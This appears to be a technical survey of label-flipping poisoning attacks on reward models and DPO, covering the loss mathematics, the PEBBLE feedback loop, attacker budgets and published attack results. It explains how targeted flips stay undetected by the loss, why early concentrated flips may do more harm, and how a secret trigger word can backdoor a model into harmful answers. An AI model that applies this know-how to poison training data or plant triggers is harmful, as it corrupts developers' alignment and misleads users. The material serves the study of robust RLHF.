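# Training reward models when an adversary corrupts part of the human preference feedback

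## Reward models, preference labels and what a flipped label does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. The agent may be a simulated robot whose actions are forces on its joints, or a language model whose action is its response to a prompt. In both cases, someone has to supply the reward function, which assigns the rewards and so determines what the agent learns to do.

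In a video game, the score can serve as the reward function, but for most tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to be a formula over sensor readings. A simple formula that roughly captures the task can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The paper's method instead learns the reward function from human choices. An annotator watches two short stretches of the agent's behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that agrees with these choices, and the agent trains on the scores. With 700 choices per task, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With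 900 choices, given in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward function.

The procedure is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) still describes it as a dominant technique for aligning language models. For language models, the annotator compares two responses to the same prompt.

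Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of scores because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily. On the robotics tasks, a network that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than one that learned to predict the total reward of a segment, probably because the scale of rewards varies so much. However, each comparison provides very little information. It produces one preference label, which records which item the annotator preferred, and a label flip reverses that record. In these experiments, the labels arrived in repeated sessions throughout training and were the agent's only guidance about what to do, so an adversary who can reverse some of them can change the agent's goal without touching its code.

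### From choices to scores

To get scores out of choices, the reward model needs an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a score r, and the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

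For a segment, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. The margin, m, is the score of the preferred item minus the score of the other. The predicted probability of this preference is 50% when m is 0, 90% when m is 2.20, and 99% when m is 4.60. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Because the choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, the labels cannot determine the zero point of the scale. For language models, the zero point can even differ between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the best policy.

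Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one label the penalty is the cross-entropy loss,

ℓ(m) = −log σ(m),

with natural logarithms. It is 0.11 at a margin of 2.20, 0.69 at zero and 2.30 at −2.20. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the most common objective for reward models. If annotators compare the same pair n times and w of them prefer the first item, the total loss is lowest where σ(m) = w/n, that is, at m = log(w / (n − w)). Nine wins to one give log 9, or 2.20.

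The lone dissenter in that example may not have made a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that people judge preferences under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Bradley–Terry allows for some disagreement, but the amount it predicts shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, while the rate of human error does not. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

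### The pull of a single label

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the slope of the loss determines how hard one label pushes on its margin:

dℓ/dm = σ(m) − 1.

The size of this slope, 1 − σ(m), is the probability the model gave to the response the annotator did not choose, so a label the model already predicts well hardly changes the model. Flipping the label changes the pair's loss to −log σ(−m), whose slope is σ(m), so the update reverses direction and changes size. The table gives the margin in the direction of the true preference.

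| Margin before the flip | Pull of the correct label | Pull of the flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 (model wrong) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2.20 (model right) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 5.00 (model right, very confident) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

Wang and colleagues state that swapping the two sides of a pair multiplies its gradient by −exp(m). Their method sometimes calls for a negative weight on a training pair. They implemented this by swapping the pair's labels, which had the unwanted effect of scaling the intended gradient by exp(m).

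As the model becomes more confident in the correct ranking of a pair, correct labels have less effect on the margin and a flipped label has more. The nine-to-one pair settles at a margin of 2.20 because nine labels push the margin up by 0.1 each there, and the tenth pushes it down by 0.9.

A flipped label's pull on the margin never exceeds 1, but it never fades either. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, examined this in direct preference optimization, a close relative of reward modelling. They used influence functions, which estimate how far the learned parameters move when a small share of flipped data is added to the training set. They found that as the model's disagreement with a flipped label grows without limit, the label's influence levels off at a constant above zero. Under an ordinary loss, then,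 no label is so implausible that it stops affecting training.

### Training the policy directly on the labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to do without a separate reward model. In standard RLHF for language models, the policy π maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. That problem has a known solution. The best policy gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

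π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and drops out of the difference. What remains is a margin that needs nothing except the policy and the reference,

m = β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))],

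where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. DPO puts this margin into the same loss, −log σ(m), and trains the language model on it directly.

Everything in the table therefore still applies. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and a flipped label gets the same gradient weight as a correct one. The imbalance between them develops as the policy learns. A flip now directly trains the language model to make the worse response more likely, and there is no separate reward model to check first.

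For log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a linear function of its features up to a normalising term, flipping a label shifts its DPO gradient by a constant, βv, whatever the policy has learned so far. Here v is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds on this result. The constant shift is consistent with the table because a flip removes the correct label's pull and adds the opposite one, and the two pulls sum to 1 in every row. The margin determines how much of that total comes from each. How much the flip moves the parameters depends on how different the two responses are, which both attacker and defender can compute before training begins. For general neural networks, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives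 an equally exact expression, but there the shift changes as the parameters change.

### Eight flips among a hundred labels

In one example, annotators compare ten pairs made up of twenty different items. They compare each pair ten times, and the better item wins nine of the ten comparisons. A reward model that can set every margin freely gives all ten pairs a margin of 2.20. Eight of the hundred labels then flip.

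Suppose first that the eight flips are random. Each label then has an 8% chance of being flipped, and the expected share of wins for the better item drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.836. The margin at that share is log(0.836 / 0.164), about 1.63. In any actual draw, the effect varies by pair. A pair with no flips keeps its margin of 2.20, while a pair with one win flipped falls to eight wins against two, a margin of 1.39. Eight random flips would reverse the ranking of one of the ten pairs only about once in 1,200 tries.

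A manipulator with the same eight flips can use all of them on one pair and turn eight of its nine wins into losses. The score becomes one to nine and the margin becomes −2.20. The other nine pairs don't change.

| Labels | Margin of the targeted pair | Margin of the other nine | Average loss after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Eight flips at random (expected share) | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.45 |
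| Eight flips on one pair | −2.20 | 2.20 | 0.33 |

As the last column shows, random flips make the data harder to fit, which a developer watching the loss could notice. After the targeted flips, every pair again splits nine to one, so the reward model fits the corrupted labels exactly as well as it fitted the clean ones. Eight flips were also more than the attacker needed to reverse the preference. Five would have left the pair at four to six, which already puts the worse item ahead, and a pair that starts at six to four needs only two.

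The example simplifies by treating each pair independently. A real reward model scores all behaviour with the same parameters, so flipping labels on one pair also changes the scores of similar items. This can help the defence, because honest labels on similar pairs pull the targeted margin back up. It can also spread the damage to behaviour that no annotator compared.

### Noise and manipulation

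A flip rate of 8% can describe either random label noise or a poisoning attack. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes them by how the examples are selected. Under noise, a random process determines which examples are open to corruption, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker chooses the targets within a budget.

Random noise is fairly harmless to a learner with enough data. Suppose a candidate rule errs on a share R of clean examples. If every label flips with probability η, the rule's expected disagreement with the noisy labels is η + (1 − 2η)R. As long as η is below one half, this rises with R, so the best rule on clean labels is also the best, in expectation, on noisy ones. The same arithmetic produced the 1.63. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from the AI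 company Anthropic, is inconsistent. If a quarter of all labels flipped independently, a nine-to-one pair would on average become seven to three and its margin would fall to 0.85, a weak signal that still favors the right response.

Diochnos also considers an intermediate case, malicious classification noise, in which a coin toss decides which labels an adversary may touch and the adversary decides whether to flip each of them. The number of examples that suffices under random noise also suffices here. In the ten-pair example, an adversary who gets a random 8% of the labels and reverses only those that favour the better item lowers the expected margin to 1.57, compared with 1.63 under random flipping. But if the adversary can choose which labels to corrupt, a fairly modest budget can lead the same learning principle to a catastrophically bad rule.

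Honest errors, however, can be correlated across annotators, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) simulate a short-sighted annotator who gives more weight to the end of a segment than to its beginning. If all annotators share this bias, their errors concentrate on segments that start well and finish badly, and asking more annotators about the same pair won't help. The reward model then goes wrong much as it would under attack, even though nobody chose which segments to mislabel.

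A manipulator flips labels for a purpose. Casper and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers the harmful response whenever a conversation contains a certain phrase, so that the trained model misbehaves when the phrase appears and otherwise seems normal. In 2023 they wrote that it was unclear whether such attacks were feasible. Researchers have since built several and measured the damage.

A single label gives little sign of whether it was flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives the lowest possible error rate for an observer who knows a pair's true margin d, sees one label, and considers a flip and an honest record equally likely beforehand. That rate is 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), or 10% at a margin of 2.20 and 38% at 0.5. It is higher on close pairs because an honest annotator often produces the same label that a manipulator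 would. The paper's sufficient condition for identifying every flip among 10,000 labels, one per pair, is that margins exceed about 9.2. At that margin, honest annotators would disagree about once in 10,000 comparisons.

In practice, observers also do not know the true margin. In the ten-pair example, the labels on the targeted pair are the same ones honest annotators would give if the other item were better, so those ten labels alone are not enough to tell whether an adversary corrupted them or the other item is better. Any evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as honest labels on similar pairs or the same annotators' other answers.

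## The training loop that asks for preferences at fixed intervals

In the ten-pair example, all the labels existed before training began, as they do in some real methods. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, some of it labelled, and never act in their environment. A flipped label can distort what such an agent learns, but it can't change which pairs the annotators see. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the agent keeps acting while labels arrive in repeated sessions, and each session's pairs come from behaviour that earlier labels helped to shape.

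### The loop in PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed *PEBBLE* to get more out of each label. Christiano and colleagues' agents learned from fresh experience and then discarded it, whereas PEBBLE keeps past states, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), maintains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that follows an action, and moves the policy towards actions with high estimates. The query interval K sets the number of environment steps between feedback sessions, and M sets the number of pairs per session.

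1. **Explore without labels.** For the first 10,000 steps, the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state in the buffer. An untrained agent moves at random, which gives annotators little to judge. Exploration fills the buffer with more varied behaviour.
2. **Choose pairs.** Every K steps, the program selects M pairs of segments from the buffer.
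3. **Collect labels.** An annotator compares each pair, and the program adds the M labels to a dataset that keeps all the earlier ones.
4. **Update the reward model.** An ensemble of three small neural networks trains on this dataset with the cross-entropy loss.
5. **Relabel.** The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer.
6. **Train the policy.** The agent acts for another K steps while SAC updates the Q-function and the policy on random samples from the buffer. The loop then returns to step 2.

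On locomotion tasks, K was 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. A budget of 1,400 labels for Walker, a two-legged robot, meant ten sessions of 140. With that budget, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Human annotators taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Needing fewer labels also makes each one more valuable to a manipulator, who can corrupt 10% of those 50 by flipping five.

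The reward model changes at every session, so without relabelling the buffer would mix rewards from old and new reward models. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance significantly, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still relabels the whole buffer after each reward update. If corrupt labels make the reward model wrong, relabelling immediately spreads its errors to all stored experience, including steps from before the attack. Once later labels correct the reward model, the next relabelling removes the wrong rewards from the whole buffer. However, the flipped labels stay in the dataset and continue to influence the reward model.

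### Scripted teachers and their mistakes

Experiments that repeat training ten times, with thousands of labels each time, can't rely on people. Researchers use a scripted teacher instead, a program that knows the true reward of both segments and labels the pair accordingly. The scripted teacher in the PEBBLE experiments never made mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with more realistic teachers, which all follow one procedure:

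1. If neither segment's total true reward reaches a skip threshold, discard the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, record a tie, which trains the reward model towards a probability of 50%.
3. Otherwise, prefer A to B with probability σ(β(R_A − R_B)). Here R is the segment's true reward, with a weight of γ^(H−t) on step t of a segment of H steps.
4. Flip the resulting label with probability ε.

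A very large β makes the choice in step 3 deterministic. Each of the six teachers except the Oracle has one fault.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β very large | Always prefers the segment with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of the Oracle's labels at random |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which neither segment is good enough |
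| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | Records a tie when the segments are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of a segment |

The Skip and Equal thresholds are each 10% of the current policy's average return over the length of a segment, so they rise as the agent improves. For the Myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment receive about 65% of the weight.

PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that give wrong labels. On Quadruped, Skip and Equal were more useful than the Oracle.

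*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) varied the Mistake teacher's flip rate. The table gives PEBBLE's average results on Walker, where the maximum return is 1,000, and on Button Press, a robot-arm task.

| Flip rate | Walker: return | Button Press: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 877 | 100% |
| 10% | 749 | 93% |
| 30% | 431 | 22% |

PEBBLE received twice as many labels at a 30% error rate as at 10% (1,000 instead of 500 on Walker, and 20,000 instead of 10,000 on Button Press), but the extra labels did not make up for the errors.

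The same flip rate can do far more damage in other setups. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also tested Button Press with 10% mistakes, using MRN, a later algorithm designed to need fewer labels. MRN's success rate was only 16%, and it fell to 2.3% with 15% mistakes. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that several successors of PEBBLE matched or beat it when errors were rare but became ineffective as the error rate rose. They concluded that trying to use fewer labels had made the algorithms rely too much on label quality. *SENIOR* (2025), which has its own method for choosing pairs, also reports serious harm from 10% wrong labels on two manipulation tasks.

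These results look worse than the arithmetic for random noise predicts, but it assumes enough data and a learner that finds the best overall rule. A neural network can instead memorise individual wrong labels, and in this loop the policy starts training on the reward model long before all the labels arrive.

### Which pairs the annotators see

The simplest way to choose pairs in step 2 is at random. Disagreement sampling draws a larger random batch and keeps the pairs on which the three networks' predictions vary most. Entropy sampling keeps the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, meaning their margin is near zero.

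For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues found that both methods beat random choice on Quadruped but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. The B-Pref experiments confirmed the advantage on Quadruped. They also showed that spreading the pairs as widely as possible over the recorded behaviour did no better than random choice. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several objectives from different teachers, reports a consistent but small advantage for entropy sampling on a simulated cheetah.

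In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for these modest gains. They ran PEBBLE on a small navigation task and compared the selected segments with the places the current policy visited. Random and disagreement sampling both tended to select segments from places where the agent no longer went. Labels on such segments may improve the reward model overall but do little for the current policy. Drawing pairs only from recent experience improved performance significantly. On locomotion tasks, taking even 20% of the pairs from the whole buffer worsened the results.

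Uncertainty sampling gives a manipulator more chances to flip labels unnoticed, because it more often selects pairs that are close in true quality, and flips on close pairs are the hardest to detect. In B-Pref, the Equal teacher recorded more ties on pairs chosen for uncertainty than on pairs chosen by other methods. However, a flip on a close pair reverses only a small difference in true reward.

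### Query interval and batch size

Published setups differ widely in how often they collect preferences and how many they collect per session. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) used small, frequent sessions, while the PEBBLE locomotion experiments used large, infrequent ones.

| Setup | Steps between sessions | Labels per session | Sessions | Total labels |
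|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Walker | 20,000 | 140 | 10 | 1,400 |
| B-Pref, manipulation | 5,000 | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Language-model feedback (2024) | 5,000 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cao and colleagues, manipulation | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cao and colleagues, human volunteers | 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

Cao and colleagues started from their standard manipulation setup and either cut the batch to 25, 10 or 5 labels or lengthened the interval between sessions to 10,000 or 20,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% with five labels per session, and also with sessions every 20,000 steps. Their own method, the residual reward model, did better. It starts from a prior reward available before training, such as the negative distance from the robot's hand to an object, and uses the labels only to learn a correction. With a prior reward written by hand or by a language model, the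 success rate stayed at 85% or more. With a prior learned from demonstrations, the method performed poorly on small batches.

These tests do not isolate the effect of the interval, because the total number of labels also fell. Five labels every 5,000 steps make 500 labels over 500,000 steps, and 50 labels every 20,000 steps make 1,250, compared with 5,000 in the standard setup. PEBBLE may have failed because it received too few labels, received them too rarely, or both. A test with 200 labels every 20,000 steps would keep the total at 5,000 and isolate the effect of the interval.

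The B-Pref experiments held the total number of labels fixed while changing the session size over time. One schedule used the same number of labels in every session. A decreasing schedule doubled the first session and shrank later ones roughly in proportion to T/(t + T), where t is the current step and T is the episode length. An increasing schedule halved the first session and enlarged later ones. Neither changing schedule brought a big gain in most environments. All of these runs used the Oracle, so they show only that the timing of correct labels matters little.

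*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, however, uses a schedule that collects feedback more often at the start of training. Early feedback grounds the reward model and reduces the influence of the network's random starting values, while longer gaps later give the agent time to adapt to each new reward model. An adversary with access only to early training can therefore corrupt a larger share of the labels than it could if feedback were collected at fixed intervals.

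The prior reward in Cao and colleagues' method does not come from preference labels, so flipped labels cannot change it. On Button Press with 10% mistakes, the method achieved a 98.8% success rate with a hand-written prior, compared with 16% for MRN. With 15% mistakes, its success rate fell to 46%. A good prior thus reduces the dependence on labels, but the learned correction can still override it. This also allows correct labels to overcome a bad prior, and they brought the agent to 100% success even when the prior's sign was reversed.

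### How corruption compounds

A flipped label enters the loop at step 3. The reward model fits it, relabelling applies the resulting error to the whole buffer, the Q-function learns from the wrong rewards, and the policy follows the Q-function. The program then selects the next pairs from the new experience this policy produces.

Suppose a manipulator flips labels in the first few sessions so that standing still is preferred to stumbling forward. The agent learns to stand still, and the buffer fills with examples of standing. In later sessions, honest annotators mostly compare one way of standing with another. Their labels are correct but contain little information about walking.

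Cheng and colleagues directly observed how labels affect the policy. After the exploration phase, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the Q-function, which then has to learn from a reward model that has seen only a few labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, performance on Walker and Quadruped dropped sharply at this point. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the biased Q-function erasing what the policy had gained during exploration. PEBBLE's performance drops somewhat even without much noise, and RIME reduces this drop with a warm start, in which the reward model also trains during exploration.

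The policy's effect on the next pairs depends on how the program selects them. Suppose sessions come every 5,000 steps and the program draws segments at random from everything since the first step. At the tenth session, the latest 5,000 steps make up a tenth of the buffer, so only 1% of pairs consist entirely of the newest behaviour and 19% contain at least one segment of it. The older experience limits how much a sudden change in the policy can alter the pairs. Hu and colleagues' method draws only on recent experience, which removes most of this limit. The method makes honest labels more useful, but it should also give corrupted labels more influence over what the annotators see next.

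Disagreement sampling may also fail to reselect pairs whose labels were flipped. All three networks train on the same labels, so if the flips are consistent, the networks can learn the same wrong ranking and agree on the affected pairs. If honest labels contradict the flips, the networks are more likely to disagree, and the program may select those pairs again. These consequences follow from how the loop works, but the experiments on pair selection described here did not test them.

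Language models can go through the same cycle. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which developers train a reward model on preference data, update the policy to raise its score, and sample new response pairs from the updated policy. It names Claude and the LLaMA series as systems where this has worked. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies such rounds with a much larger reward model supplying the labels, as a scripted teacher would. Each round's new pairs come only from the latest policy, so there is no stored older behaviour among them to dilute the effect of a corrupted previous round. Labels from earlier rounds can still limit the damage if the developers keep training on them.

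### The same budget, early or spread out

In Cao and colleagues' standard setup, the training loop collects 50 labels every 5,000 steps for 500,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 labels over 100 sessions. A corruption budget of 10% allows 500 flips. The adversary can flip five labels in every session, or every label in the first ten sessions and none afterwards. Either way, 10% of the dataset is corrupt by the end of training, but the reward model trains on very different data before then.

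| After session | Steps | Share flipped: five per session | Share flipped: first ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 250,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 500,000 | 10% | 10% |

With early flips, correct labels do not form a majority until after session 20, a fifth of the way through training. If the later pairs resemble the early ones, the correct labels then outweigh the flips, and the final reward model may be similar under both plans. But the policy has still spent up to 100,000 steps learning from a badly wrong reward. And if the agent has stopped producing the behaviour that the early sessions covered, the reward model may never get correct labels for it.

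Early flips are not necessarily worse in every respect, because a flip pulls harder on a confident reward model than on an untrained one. However, a late flip also has thousands of honest labels against it. Spreading the flips across sessions also lets the manipulator choose the five most damaging pairs out of 50 in each session, instead of having to flip all 50.

The experiments with the Mistake teacher tested only random flips spread evenly over training, and the B-Pref schedules varied the timing of correct labels only. None of these experiments compared early flips with late ones, so the claim that early flips do more harm in the PEBBLE loop remains an inference.

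*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) measured the effect of corruption timing in a simpler problem. A recommender shows five items in each round, observes the user's click, and learns which items attract clicks. An adversary can erase clicks during 100,000 of a million rounds, either in blocks of 10,000 spread over the whole run or all at the start. The study compared six algorithms by cumulative regret, the total shortfall compared with always showing the best items. On synthetic data, regret was about 2.6 to 28 times as high with early corruption as with spread-out corruption. For the standard algorithm CascadeUCB, it was 134,457 with early corruption and 23,290 with spread-out corruption. The largest relative increase was for an algorithm built to resist corruption, although that algorithm still had the lowest regret of the six under both timings.

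The pattern was less consistent on Movielens, a dataset of film ratings, where two of the six algorithms, including CascadeUCB, had lower regret when the corruption came early. These recommenders also have no replay buffer to relabel and no policy network to retrain, so the size of the effect may be quite different in PEBBLE.

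## What a manipulator can corrupt, and how much damage has been measured

Some manipulators control prompts, votes or the training software, as well as choosing which labels to flip and when. A defence that stops one kind of manipulator may do nothing against another.

### What the manipulator controls

Studies most often assume that the manipulator can change only the labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) justify this by noting that developers usually fix the items for comparison in advance. An attacker could corrupt labels by signing up as an annotator on a crowdwork site, paying other annotators, or infecting their devices with malware. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) also restrict the attacker to labels, and they criticise earlier attacks for requiring more than label changes. In one of those attacks, Rando and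 Tramèr (2023) added a secret word to some prompts and flipped the labels to favour harmful answers, so that the trained model would later give harmful answers when a prompt contained the word. An annotator who only ranks responses can't edit the prompts, and an odd word that recurs in the data is easier to spot than flipped labels alone.

Someone who supplies data can add whole comparisons, choosing the prompts, responses and labels. This gives more freedom than flipping existing labels, but each addition has less effect because the correct labels all stay in the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarises earlier theory in which the number of added comparisons needed to steer training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

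An ordinary chatbot user has much less access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who can write prompts and give the responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model writes every response, so the user influences the text only through the prompt. Companies that train on such votes have had reasons to consider them safe. One is that many honest users should outweigh a dishonest one.

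At the other extreme, the attacker controls the software that does the training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a platform that flips labels in its customers' datasets, but only on a topic its operator cares about. Customers with other tasks get normal results, so the platform looks trustworthy. Developers rely heavily on shared tools of this kind, and one open-source library, TRL, had over 8 million downloads by early 2025. A defence that runs on the corrupt platform offers little protection, because the operator can switch it off.

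### Budgets and Huber contamination

Researchers state the corruption budget in different units. Some use a share of the data, which fits a manipulator who controls a share of the annotators, since the number of corrupt labels then grows with the dataset. Others use a total number of flipped labels, which fits a manipulator who pays for each label or account. Wu and colleagues use a total, arguing that an attacker can create only so many fake accounts and spend only so much money. A per-query limit caps the number of corrupt labels on any one pair, which fits a developer who sends each pair to ten annotators and expects one or two to be dishonest.

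A limit on corrupt labels per query stops the manipulator from concentrating the flips. In the ten-pair example, one flip on every pair makes ten flips, more than the eight that reversed a ranking, yet the better item still wins every pair eight to two. But if each pair has only one label, a limit of one corrupt label per query lets the manipulator flip every label in the dataset.

For budgets stated as a share, robust statistics has a standard model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Under Huber contamination, every data point comes from the mixture

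(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of honest data, Q is any distribution the manipulator likes, and ε is the contaminated share. In effect, a biased coin decides for each comparison whether it comes from P or Q. The manipulator designs the bad comparisons but can't choose which honest ones they replace. Random label flips are the special case in which Q is P with every label reversed. If the manipulator controls only the labels and not the pairs, the model is close to the malicious classification noise that Diochnos describes.

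The table applies several versions of an 8% budget to the ten-pair example, with the manipulator doing as much harm as possible to one pair. The Huber contamination rows give expected values.

| Manipulator | Labels for the better and the worse item | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Flips eight labels of its choice | 1 and 9 | −2.20 |
| Adds eight new comparisons | 9 and 9 | 0 |
| Huber contamination of whole comparisons, ε = 8% | 8.28 and 8.92 | −0.07 |
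| Huber contamination of labels only, ε = 8% | 8.28 and 1.72 | 1.57 |

Flipping a preference label changes the difference between the two responses' preference counts by two, while adding a comparison changes it by one. A manipulator who reads the finished dataset before choosing which labels to flip is stronger than Huber's model allows. A guarantee proved only for Huber contamination therefore doesn't cover this manipulator, even if the percentage of corrupted data is the same.

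### Knowledge and aim

Attackers differ in whether they know the network's architecture and in how much of the dataset they can see. On robot-control tasks, Wu and colleagues found that attackers who did not know the architecture did about as well as those who did, and that success fell only slowly as attackers saw less of the data. Keeping the training details secret is thus a weak defence. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* makes the stronger assumption that the attacker knows the features the learner computes for each response. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker is a user who needs only access to the chatbot. All of these attackers corrupt data that the developer collects before training, but Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) have also attacked a learner that is still collecting labels.

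Some manipulators only want the model to perform badly, and randomly flipping preference labels can achieve that. Most attacks in the literature aim for a specific behaviour. Wu and colleagues distinguish promotion, which raises a target item in the reward model's ranking, from demotion, which lowers it. For example, a company might demote a competitor's product. Attacks in other studies aim for longer answers, a false belief or insecure code. Annotators may also misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own taste. An attacker with a specific aim usually wants everything else to keep working, since a general loss of quality would attract attention.

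### How few flips are enough

The table gives one main result from each attack study. Wu and colleagues define the success rate as how often the reward model ranks the target above other items.

| Study | Model | Data | Corrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model | PKU-SafeRLHF, 30,000 pairs | 0.3% of labels | 100% success in promoting or demoting a target |
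| *RLHFPoison* | LLaMA-7B reward model and policy | PKU-SafeRLHF, larger version | 5% of labels | Longer answers than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | Log-linear policy, trained with DPO | 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences | 7 labels (14%) | Policy moves close to the attacker's target |
| Entezami and Naseh | DistilBERT reward model | 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF | 25% of labels | Accuracy falls from 65.7% to 59.1% |
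| Hilel and colleagues | Zephyr-7B-beta | 2,000 rated responses | 10% of examples | Prefers the false answer on 51–65% of questions, up from 5% |

The 0.3% in the first row is only about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues also chose the hardest targets, promoting the response that a clean reward model ranked lowest and demoting the one it ranked highest. In another test, they trained a policy on the poisoned reward model, with a randomly chosen target response. The policy chose the target less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped. The compute needed for training limited the language-model experiments to a single run.

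The same methods needed far more flipped labels elsewhere. With 10% of the labels flipped, promotion reached about 90% success on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but just over 50% on two other robot tasks. In three Atari games, the best attacks reached close to 50% success with 5% of the labels flipped. These reward models learned from fixed collections of behaviour, not in a loop like PEBBLE's, so the results don't measure any compounding over sessions.

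Wu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of the language-model dataset to repetition. The dataset has a limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons involve items nearly identical to the target, and flipping the preference label on any of them helps the attacker.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* supports the same conclusion with theory. In DPO with log-linear policies, flipping a preference label shifts the loss gradient by a constant vector that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss, summed over all pairs, at the policy the attacker wants. Its length, ‖g‖, measures how strongly the clean data push training away from that policy, and the flips have to cancel this push. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖ / (2β) flips.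 With β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 20, that is 100 flips.

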